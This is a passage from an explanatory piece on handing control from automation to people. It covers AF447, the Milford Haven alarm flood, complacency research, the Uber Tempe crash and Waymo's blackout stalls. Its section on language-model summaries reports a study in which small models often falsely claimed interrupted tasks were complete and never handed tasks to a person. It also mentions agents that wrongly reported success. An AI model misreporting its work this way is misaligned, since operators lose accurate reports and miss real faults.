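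The BEA inferred that the pilot had probably followed the flight director's bars. The flight recorder did not capture what the flight director showed, so the investigators had to reconstruct it, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012). They recommended reviewing the flight director's design. The aviation blogger Devesh Agarwal reports that the options were to have it disengage permanently in a stall or display appropriate instructions once the stall warning sounds.

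### The captain's handoff

The captain's return was a second handoff, this time between people. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, as it had been when he left, but it was now falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The altitude alone would have been reassuring, which is why the reactor message gives the rate of change along with the temperature.

The captain's colleagues told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything". They did not tell him what they had tried, in particular that the pilot had mostly kept the nose up since the stall warning began. The BEA thought he would have needed to ask them about the sequence of events, but the urgency prevented it.

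The original fault had also ended before he arrived. About a minute after the disconnection, all three airspeed displays agreed again, but the crew did not know whether any of them was reliable. A handoff message should therefore keep updating after the person takes over and report when a failed instrument recovers. The crew's lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude also contributed to the crash, and a better message might not have made up for it.

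### Milford Haven and alarm floods

The pilots faced a handful of competing signals. A large process plant can produce hundreds, because one failure disturbs the equipment around it and each disturbance sets off its own alarms. Engineers call this an alarm flood.

The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. Lightning started a fire that upset the plant, and operators spent about five hours trying to stabilise it. A valve that should have been letting liquid out of a processing vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in and reached the flare system, which burns off excess gas. A pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. The explosion injured 26 people and did about £48 million of damage.

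Two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, according to the investigation report by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, or one every 4.8 seconds for each operator if they shared the work equally. Nobody can read an alarm, find its cause and decide what to do in under 5 seconds, so the operators could do little except acknowledge the alarms.

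The alarm priorities did not help either, because 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms were marked high priority, including many that were only for information.

HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also criticises the control room displays for not giving an overview of the process. An overview showing how much liquid was entering and leaving each vessel could have revealed the blockage, even with the valve reading open. The summary adds that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. This is a good reason to list shutdown among the permitted actions in a handoff message, so that the operator knows it is allowed.

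Automatic recovery can add to a flood of alarms. Suppose each failed restart of the reactor's pump sets off three alarms, for the trip, low flow and low pressure. Six failed restarts produce 18 alarms in 4 minutes, before the controller calls anyone. The operator then has to find the one message that matters in a list filled with alarms from the failed restarts.

### Current alarm guidance

Most guidance on alarms comes from three documents. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, first published EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the current fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA published the US standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, updated it in 2016 and has since begun a third revision. The international standard is IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

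The two standards share much of their content. According to ISA, the first international version, from 2014, was based on the US standard, and the committee then used the international version as the starting point for the 2016 US edition.

The first five rows below give the targets in ISA-18.2 for each operator. The last row comes from earlier editions of EEMUA 191.

| Measure | Guidance |
|---|---|
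| Average rate | About one alarm in 10 minutes is likely to be acceptable, and two is the most that is manageable |
| Alarm flood | Begins above 10 alarms in 10 minutes and ends below 5 |
| Time spent in floods | Less than 1% |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |
| Alarms that stay on for more than a day | Fewer than 5 |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Under 10 alarms is manageable, 20 to 100 is hard to cope with, and over 100 is excessive |

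At Milford Haven, there were about 125 alarms per operator in 10 minutes, more than 12 times the threshold for an alarm flood. Nearly 1,800 of the system's alarms were high priority, compared with about 100 if the proportion had been 5%.

A plant can spend about seven hours of a 720-hour month in alarm floods and still meet the 1% target. Even if the alarms at Milford Haven had flooded for all five hours of the upset, an otherwise quiet month would have met the target. A controller is also most likely to run out of remedies and call an operator during a flood, so a plant's average alarm rate is a poor guide to the conditions in which the operator will read the handoff message. A designer should check the rate in the ten minutes around each call.

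The 2024 edition of EEMUA 191 assesses an alarm system's condition more broadly, grading it as robust, stable, reactive or overloaded. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the edition also adds material on remote sites. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* still refers to the third edition and to the 2015 British version of the international standard.

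Several techniques in EEMUA 191 would help with the reactor. The guide separates alarms, which need a response, from events, which the system only records. The controller could log each failed restart as an event and put the total in the handoff message. A "first-up" alarm shows which alarm in a related group came first, which often points to the cause. Logical suppression hides alarms that are only consequences of a known fault, such as low flow after a pump has stopped.

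Suppressing alarms depends on a correct diagnosis. If the pump is running and a pipe has burst, the low-pressure alarm the controller hid may be the best evidence of the burst. Hidden alarms should therefore be easy to view, and the message should include how many are hidden.

### How much explanation is worth reading?

The good reactor message is about 110 words long. At a typical 240 words a minute, reading it takes nearly half a minute, or about 5% of the operator's time. It is well worth reading if it saves even one of the 5 minutes allowed for understanding the fault.

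The same message would be useless in a car or a cockpit. The crew of Air France 447 had 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and reading the message would have taken more than half of that time. A driver with 10 seconds to take over could read about 40 words, but only by looking away from the road. The length of the explanation should therefore depend on how much time the person has. The first line should be enough to act on, and the rest should add detail for someone who has time to read it.

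An explanation can help even when there is little time, if it gives a reason. *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo et al., 2015) tested spoken messages in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and preferred that message. Those who heard both drove most safely but felt worse about it. "The car is braking" resembles the fault messages on Air France 447, which also described what the automation had done without giving the cause.

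It is harder to decide whether the message should recommend an action. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two aids for pilots whose aircraft were picking up ice in a simulator. One showed where the ice was forming, and the other showed what to do about it. Both helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the display that gave instructions did more harm. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that in high-risk work, showing the situation is better than recommending an action unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

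This favours listing the reactor operator's options over recommending one, especially since the controller calls the operator only after its own remedies have failed. The argument is weaker when there is no time to choose. A pilot with a few seconds may need an instruction, and the designer must then make sure it disappears when its data are no longer valid. The flight director's bars did not reliably do this. These experiments involved drivers and pilots, and a control room operator with 10 minutes may use a message differently.

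### Summaries written by language models

A language model could turn the controller's log into a readable message in a few seconds. This is appealing for unfamiliar faults, because no engineer will have written a message for them. But the summary would be least reliable for these faults, and an operator in a hurry is unlikely to check it against the log.

A message containing a false claim that a task is complete would stop an operator from looking for the problem. Zhu and colleagues' results give some idea of the risk. They had two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, try to finish interrupted office tasks. When the models had only the evidence to work from, 218 of their 399 proposals were false claims that the task was complete. With advice from a planning program, 76 of 272 were. A separate set of checks rejected the false claims. The models were not writing summaries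 for people, and larger ones would probably do better.

The models also never handed a task to a person in 58 runs without the planner's advice, although only 9 of those runs ended with a confirmed completion. A designer therefore shouldn't let the model decide whether to send the message.

For the reactor, a fixed template can take the temperature, deadline, list of attempts and permitted actions directly from the plant's records. The model then writes only the possible explanation, which the template can label as unconfirmed and show beside the measurements it is based on.

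## Why do people take over late or wrongly?

Even with enough time and a clear message, an operator may respond late or do the wrong thing. Five causes come up repeatedly in experiments and accident reports.

| Cause | How it works | In the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Automation that seldom fails gives people little reason to check it | The operator accepts a "pump restored" message without looking at the flow |
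| Lapse of vigilance | Attention fades or wanders during long, uneventful watching | The operator is facing the right screen but misses the cooling valve creeping open |
| Lost awareness | People who don't make the decisions have a poorer grasp of the process | The operator sees a high temperature but doesn't know which pump was running |
| Lost skill | Abilities fade without use | The operator last opened the spare cooling line two years ago |
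| Startle | A sudden or baffling event disrupts thinking | The operator shuts the first valve that comes to mind |

The first two causes matter most when the controller fails to alert the operator. If it sounds an alarm after its last restart, whether the operator was watching beforehand makes little difference. But if it wrongly reports success, as many of the agents in *EngiWorld* did, only the operator can notice the failure. The other three causes can make the response late or wrong even when the alarm works.

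### Overreliance

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some people, the share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant, either high or low. For the others, it switched between high and low every 10 minutes.

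After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching what it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. This held across constant routines that were poor as well as good, so predictable performance seems to reduce checking even when it isn't especially good.

When the participants' only task was to watch for malfunctions, they caught nearly all of them, regardless of the routine's reliability. So they could see the failures, but they looked for them less when they had other work.

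Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) repeated the comparison with 12 people and moved the automated task to the centre of the display, in case participants had not been looking at it. People with the constant routine still missed more failures. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010, found the same effect in experts, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

In the 1997 study, even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight. Nobody would install a plant controller that unreliable, and a real operator may wait years for the first miss. The effect is probably stronger in real plants, but we can't tell from these experiments how much stronger.

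One of two remedies with a measured benefit is to let people experience automation failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 participants a simulated process plant and an aid that diagnosed its faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate inadequate checking.

The second is to give the task back to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned an automated monitoring task to some participants for 10 minutes in the middle of an experiment. Until then, everyone had been missing many failures. Afterwards, these participants caught significantly more than those who had not done the task by hand. The experiment had only three 30-minute sessions, so it can't show whether the benefit would last for a week. In a real plant, each planned handover would also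 be another chance for a mistake.

### Lapses of vigilance

People can miss a machine's failure even when they distrust it, because watching for rare events is tiring and dull. In a classic experiment, Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer that moved in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

People's minds also wander. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) roughly every two minutes asked airline pilots in a simulator what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director.

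The evidence is less consistent for cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis, describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, but others did not. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how long drivers had used the system, since first-time users have good reason to watch it.

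### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

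| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected anyone | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds that steering around her is no longer possible, and holds back braking for a second | Looking down |
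| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Starts to steer |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had detected the woman in plenty of time but could not predict where she was going. Every time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it often treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

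The system then handed control to the operator by design. If avoiding a collision needed harder braking than the software was permitted to use, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gently. It would not brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact.

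The operator was therefore the fallback in emergencies that the software could not handle, but the system did not alert her when the one-second wait began. It alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control 3 seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging. She could respond to an alert, but in an emergency the design relied on her to act without one.

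Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. With Volvo's braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, but the result suggests that automatic braking was one of the best safeguards against an inattentive operator.

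### What the operator and the company were doing

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console where she had put the phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and happened during her first lap, on the same stretch of road as the crash. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last 3 minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records show no interaction then.

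The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Operators had presumably learned from nearly every trip to expect that nothing would happen.

Uber's rules required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel. The company could have checked this on the camera recordings but rarely did. It had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. The operator had never been reprimanded and had earned an award for her performance a few months earlier.

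Arizona's supervision was also weak. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the state's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, and officials collected no safety information from the companies.

The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reports that they put that time at two to four seconds. They named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

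### Does watching the operator help?

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The NTSB welcomed both changes but had no data on their effect.

Going by the timings, a gaze monitor that sounded after three seconds of looking away would have sounded about three seconds before impact, which is as long as the operator had needed for her earlier takeover. That alone might not have saved the woman. The monitor would have helped more by catching the operator's 26.5-second glance on the first lap, after which someone could have taken the operator off the road.

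Attention monitoring changes behaviour, but not always in the intended way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2024) followed 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. The car warned them when it did not detect enough force on the steering wheel. After the first week, warnings that escalated beyond the first reminder fell by 64%, because drivers responded faster. But the longer they used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after a warning. They had learned to keep the warnings from escalating, but the study doesn't show that they became better at noticing failures.

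A camera that tracks a driver's eyes is harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel, but it can't detect whether the driver is thinking about the road. People in the 1997 experiment missed failures on a display directly in front of them. Attention monitoring is therefore good at detecting that a driver is watching television but poor at detecting daydreaming.

### Does "complacency" blame the operator unfairly?

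Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often a sensible person would check the machine. Operators have other work, and a machine that seldom fails needs few checks, so even someone who divides their attention well will miss a failure now and then.

Suppose a reactor's controller fails to report one fault a year, and checking the coolant flow takes 10 seconds. An operator who checked every 5 minutes, day and night, would spend 292 hours a year looking for that one fault. No manager would schedule this, yet after an accident, investigators might still criticise the operator for not having looked.

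Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that calling operators "complacent" relabels what happened without explaining it. If the only evidence of complacency is that the operators missed something, complacency can't explain why they missed it.

Bahner and colleagues answered much of this with the same 2008 experiment. They worked out in advance which readings a participant needed to verify each diagnosis, then counted how many the participant looked at, which was generally too few. This let them measure complacency separately from its consequences, against a standard that doesn't depend on hindsight. The standard is still debatable, because fully verifying every diagnosis may be more than a busy person should do. Parasuraman and Manzey conceded part of the point in their 2010 review, where they described complacency as a matter of how people direct their attention when tasks compete,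 not as a character flaw.

The Tempe crash complicates both sides' arguments. The human factors website Visual Expert calls the investigators' conclusion surprising, because they accepted that people are poor at monitoring automation and then named the operator's poor monitoring as the probable cause. However, a television show, rather than another duty, distracted her from her job of supervising the car. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

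The objection is much more persuasive as advice to designers. A company that leaves each operator alone in a car for hours with nothing to do can expect some of them to stop watching, whoever is to blame. In the reactor, an independent low-flow alarm would detect the unreported fault without using any of the operator's 292 hours.

### Lost awareness of the process

Someone who has been watching attentively may still take over badly, because following a machine's decisions is different from making them. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 by having people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules. They compared five arrangements, ranging from no help, through the program recommending or choosing an option, to full automation. Then the program failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

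People who had lost awareness under automation took longer to decide after the failure. Those under full automation knew the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant. The study attributes this mainly to processing information passively instead of actively. The loss was smaller when participants kept some control over the decisions.

This is the narrow form of the out-of-the-loop problem, and the obvious remedy is to automate less. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a task or took over later stages, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information.

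They measured the relationship with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. With more automation, routine performance improved (+0.51, from 16 studies), but performance after the automation failed got worse (−0.34, from nine studies). They called this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall farther.

The second figure is less reliable than the first. Of the nine studies behind it, five found worse performance after a breakdown, three found little or no relationship and one found a slight improvement. Many of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so the correlations show the direction of a difference but not its size. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students.

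The paper's best-known conclusion is that the damage is greatest when automation goes beyond analysing the situation and starts choosing actions. For the studies that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Six studies crossed it, but the paper's results list a breakdown figure for only two, both from a group that included two of the paper's authors. The conclusion is plausible and fits Sarter and Schroeder's finding that wrong instructions harmed pilots more than wrong information did, but two studies are too few to support a design rule.

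Other researchers doubt that such findings carry over to real work. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that laboratory results cannot predict how people will perform in complex systems, because these differ in kind from simple ones. They later tested professional operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room and did not find the trade-off. Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that the experiment did not properly test what happens when automation fails. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens had already defended the trade-off as a useful model for designers if they simplify it in some places and elaborate it in others.

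Partial automation may not be the best compromise either. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which Endsley and David Kaber explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. In the figures that Onnasch and colleagues took from it, awareness improved as automation increased, and performance after a breakdown was almost unrelated to the level of automation.

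Even if less automation does help people take over, it can make a system less safe overall. Suppose the reactor's controller clears 990 of every 1,000 faults by itself, and the operator, who is out of practice, clears half of the other 10. That leaves 5 unresolved. If the operator instead has to choose every remedy, the first try clears only 970 faults, but the operator stays alert enough to clear 80% of the other 30. That leaves 6 unresolved.

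Adaptive automation is meant to avoid this choice by changing the amount of automation as conditions change. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, attributes many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to designers who fix its type and level in advance. The 10-minute return to manual control in the 1996 experiment is a simple form of adaptive automation, and it improved monitoring. A more ambitious form gives the machine extra tasks when the person is overloaded. This could reduce the workload, but the person would then be least involved just as a problem was developing. It also adds handoffs, and the operator has to keep track of which tasks the machine is handling.

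For the reactor, a reasonable compromise would be to let the operator choose the remedy for minor faults that leave at least an hour to respond. The plant loses little if the operator is slow, and the operator stays familiar with the equipment. Nobody has measured how much this would help, and the extra interruptions could do harm on a busy shift.

### Lost manual skill

Casner and colleagues sampled the pilots' thoughts during a study of whether years of automated flight had eroded their skills. The 16 airline pilots all flew the Boeing 747-400 and had an average of about 17,800 hours in the air. For the study, they flew in a full simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

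Most of the 16 pilots could still hold a course, speed and altitude when flying by hand, though only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The main exception was a busy climb after an abandoned landing, when pilots who followed the flight director by hand made speed errors more often.

The pilots did worse on skills that required thinking. They had to navigate an arrival and an abandoned landing without the flight computer, something none of them ever practised. Only one of the 16 did so without a significant error. Seven missed the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. They could still operate the older radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

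The researchers then switched off the automatic failure warnings and made instruments fail. Pilots found it much easier to notice a fault than to work out which reading to believe. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. Seven of the 11 who did compare them also strayed.

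An older study by Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) found the same split in pilots who had not flown for four months. Bainbridge had expected physical skills to fade, but these results suggest that diagnostic skills are at greater risk in a cockpit. This is worrying for the reactor, where opening a valve is easy and the operator's hardest task is finding out why the pump keeps tripping.

The 2014 study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, or whether automation was the reason, because it had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation and no earlier scores for the same pilots. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in these errors between pilots. This fits the idea that people keep their skills by following what the automation does, but it's also possible that less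 capable pilots daydream more.

Periodic manual control is therefore a partial remedy. It maintains hand-flying skills but does little for diagnosis, and pilots who hand-fly while following the flight director may not even practise reading their instruments. Casner and colleagues suggest practising thinking skills as well, in flight or on a simulator, and point to evidence that computer-based trainers can help. They also suggest that pilots monitor the automation more actively, but question whether people can keep that up with a system that seldom fails.

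A plant could follow the same advice by giving operators a set of unexplained readings once a month and asking them to find the fault. The exercise takes an hour at a desk and doesn't require anyone to operate the reactor.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. The body tenses, the heart speeds up, and people find it hard to think for a few seconds or sometimes longer. Surprise occurs when events don't match expectations. It can occur without a loud noise, and it can last much longer than startle because the person has to abandon one explanation and find another. Pilots often experience both at once, and accident reports tend not to separate them.

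Simulator studies are better evidence about surprise. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. When the stall was a surprise, the pilots had more trouble following the recovery steps, even though they knew them from training.

In the last instrument failure in Casner and colleagues' study, the researchers blocked the system that measures airspeed, the same kind of fault the crew of Air France 447 faced. All 16 pilots commented on the problem, and 15 diagnosed it. But 15 also came close enough to a stall to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column as a warning. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the others had between 4 and 13.

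Pilots who reported at least occasional practice with puzzling instruments did no better in any of the failures. An earlier experiment suggests why. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that are standard in airline training. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when each emergency came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Pilots who are always told in training what is about to fail learn the response but get no practice in recognising when to use it.

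The remedy is to make training less predictable, which has some direct support. In a 2018 experiment, Landman and colleagues trained one group of pilots on control problems in a predictable order and another on varied, unannounced problems. The second group did better when both groups then faced a new problem without warning. The test came soon after training, so it doesn't show how long the advantage lasts.

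Design can also make those first moments matter less. A pilot near a stall has seconds, and startle can use up most of them. The reactor's operator has 10 minutes, so a few seconds of confusion matter only if the operator does something irreversible while confused. The panel can require a second press before accepting an irreversible command.

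## What happens when many machines ask for help at once?

A well-trained, alert operator who gets a clear message can still respond too late if they are busy with another machine. Suppose one operator looks after ten reactors like the one in the example, and a dip in voltage trips the cooling pumps in two of them. Both controllers alert the operator at minute 5. The operator takes 2 minutes to reach the panels and 8 more to deal with the first reactor, finishing at minute 15. Dealing with the second would take until minute 23, but it reaches its temperature limit at minute 20, so the automatic shutdown has to stop it. The human response time in the timing rule must therefore include any wait for an operator to become free.

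This problem doesn't show up in the average workload. If each of ten reactors calls once a month and each call takes 10 minutes, the operator spends 100 minutes a month on calls, or about 0.2% of the time. If the calls were independent, a given call would have roughly a 1 in 400 chance of arriving within 10 minutes of the one before. But staffing for average demand works only when the machines fail for unrelated reasons. A voltage dip affects every pump on the same supply, so the calls arrive together.

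### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut stalled Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco. A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E had blacked out nearly a third of the city, including many traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

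Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first traffic signals went dark around noon, and the cars had few problems for hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some of them back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

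Other figures come from Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* and from a city hearing on March 2, 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised the hearing, and The Voice of San Francisco reported on it.

| Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|
| 829 cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. | Company |
| More than 7,000 dark signals crossed that day | Company |
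| 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | Company |
| Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself | Company |
| 31 calls from the city to Waymo's hotline for emergency responders | City |
| 53 minutes on hold during one call | City |
| An ambulance delayed for 40 minutes, and crews obstructed on the way to two fires | City |

At a conference with the regulator in early January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. The company disclosed the 1,593 stops three weeks later.

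That total works out to about two stops per car, and SFCTA mistakes stops for cars when it describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled. The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that it could not always tell whether a car had needed the help. The total also counts a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour one. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

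Waymo and the city roughly agree on how many cars needed someone to retrieve them. SFCTA reports at least 63, just under 4% of the stops. They differ on who retrieved them. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency responders had moved, but Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told the hearing that responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the fleet.

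The same event also overloaded the hotline, so city staff who wanted to report a car blocking a fire engine had to wait behind other callers. Mayor Daniel Lurie got round this by texting Waymo's chief executive directly. According to Mass Transit's *CA*, he sent her five messages in three hours, listing blocked streets and asking her to take the cars off the road. Direct contact like this is useful in a crisis, but fire crews need a hotline that someone answers.

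### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, a distant person advises an automated vehicle, which keeps control of its own driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's assistants do not watch cars continuously. When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it sends an assistant a specific question and can use or reject the reply. A separate team in the United States deals with collisions and emergency responders.

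In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Waymo reported a median one-way connection delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. These delays don't include the time a question waits for a free assistant.

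### Senator Markey's inquiry

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about the remote assistants for their automated vehicles. None of the seven would disclose how often assistants step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can calculate how many assistants a fleet needs.

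Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. Those assistants need a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla was also unusual because its assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

The companies' network delays also varied.

| Company | Stated one-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140, and 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
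| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 in the other direction |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They acknowledge that nobody has established a similar limit for remote advice. A car stopped at a junction, waiting for advice on whether to cross, can probably tolerate much longer delays than one being steered remotely.

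All seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The inquiry's counterexample is a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after an assistant gave the car wrong information. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated that case.

Several companies added that a car that cannot reach an assistant in time will stop in a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road. This is a reasonable fallback for a single car, but if a network failure cuts off a whole fleet, hundreds of cars may need somewhere to stop at once.

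### How long would a car wait?

A queue can form suddenly, as a small calculation shows. The inputs are assumptions, because Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help or how long an answer takes. Suppose all 829 cars are driving at once, each drives 3 minutes on average before it asks a question, an answer takes 30 seconds, and 70 assistants serve only these cars.

If no car ever had to wait, each would ask one question every 3.5 minutes (3 minutes driving and half a minute getting an answer). The 829 cars would then ask 237 questions a minute and keep 118 assistants busy. But 70 assistants can give only 140 answers a minute. At that rate, each car gets an answer once every 5.9 minutes. It spends 3.5 of those minutes driving or getting its answer, and the other 2.4 waiting in the queue. As a formula:

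average wait = (cars × answer time ÷ assistants) − driving time − answer time

The formula works only when there are too few assistants to keep up. A result of zero or less means cars wait very little. With these inputs, about 340 of the 829 cars would be queued at any moment and another 70 would be getting an answer.

| Change to the assumptions | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 minutes |
| Cars drive 4 minutes between questions | 1.4 minutes |
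| Cars drive 5 minutes between questions | 25 seconds |
| Cars drive 6 minutes between questions (half as often) | About 1 second |
| 140 assistants instead of 70 | Almost none |
| 18 of the 70 assistants are busy with other cities | 4.5 minutes |
| Each answer takes a minute | 7.8 minutes |

Halving the number of questions or doubling the staff removes nearly all of the wait. The one-second figure comes from a standard queueing model in which questions arrive at random. With 70 assistants, there is almost no queue when cars drive for more than about 5.4 minutes between questions, but below that, each minute less of driving adds a minute of waiting. This abrupt change may be why Waymo's cars managed for most of the afternoon and then got into trouble within an hour.

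The same 70 assistants would seem more than enough on an ordinary day. If each of 3,000 cars made one 30-second request an hour, only 25 assistants would be busy on average. Of these, 18 would be serving cars outside the group of 829, which gives the table's figure for other cities.

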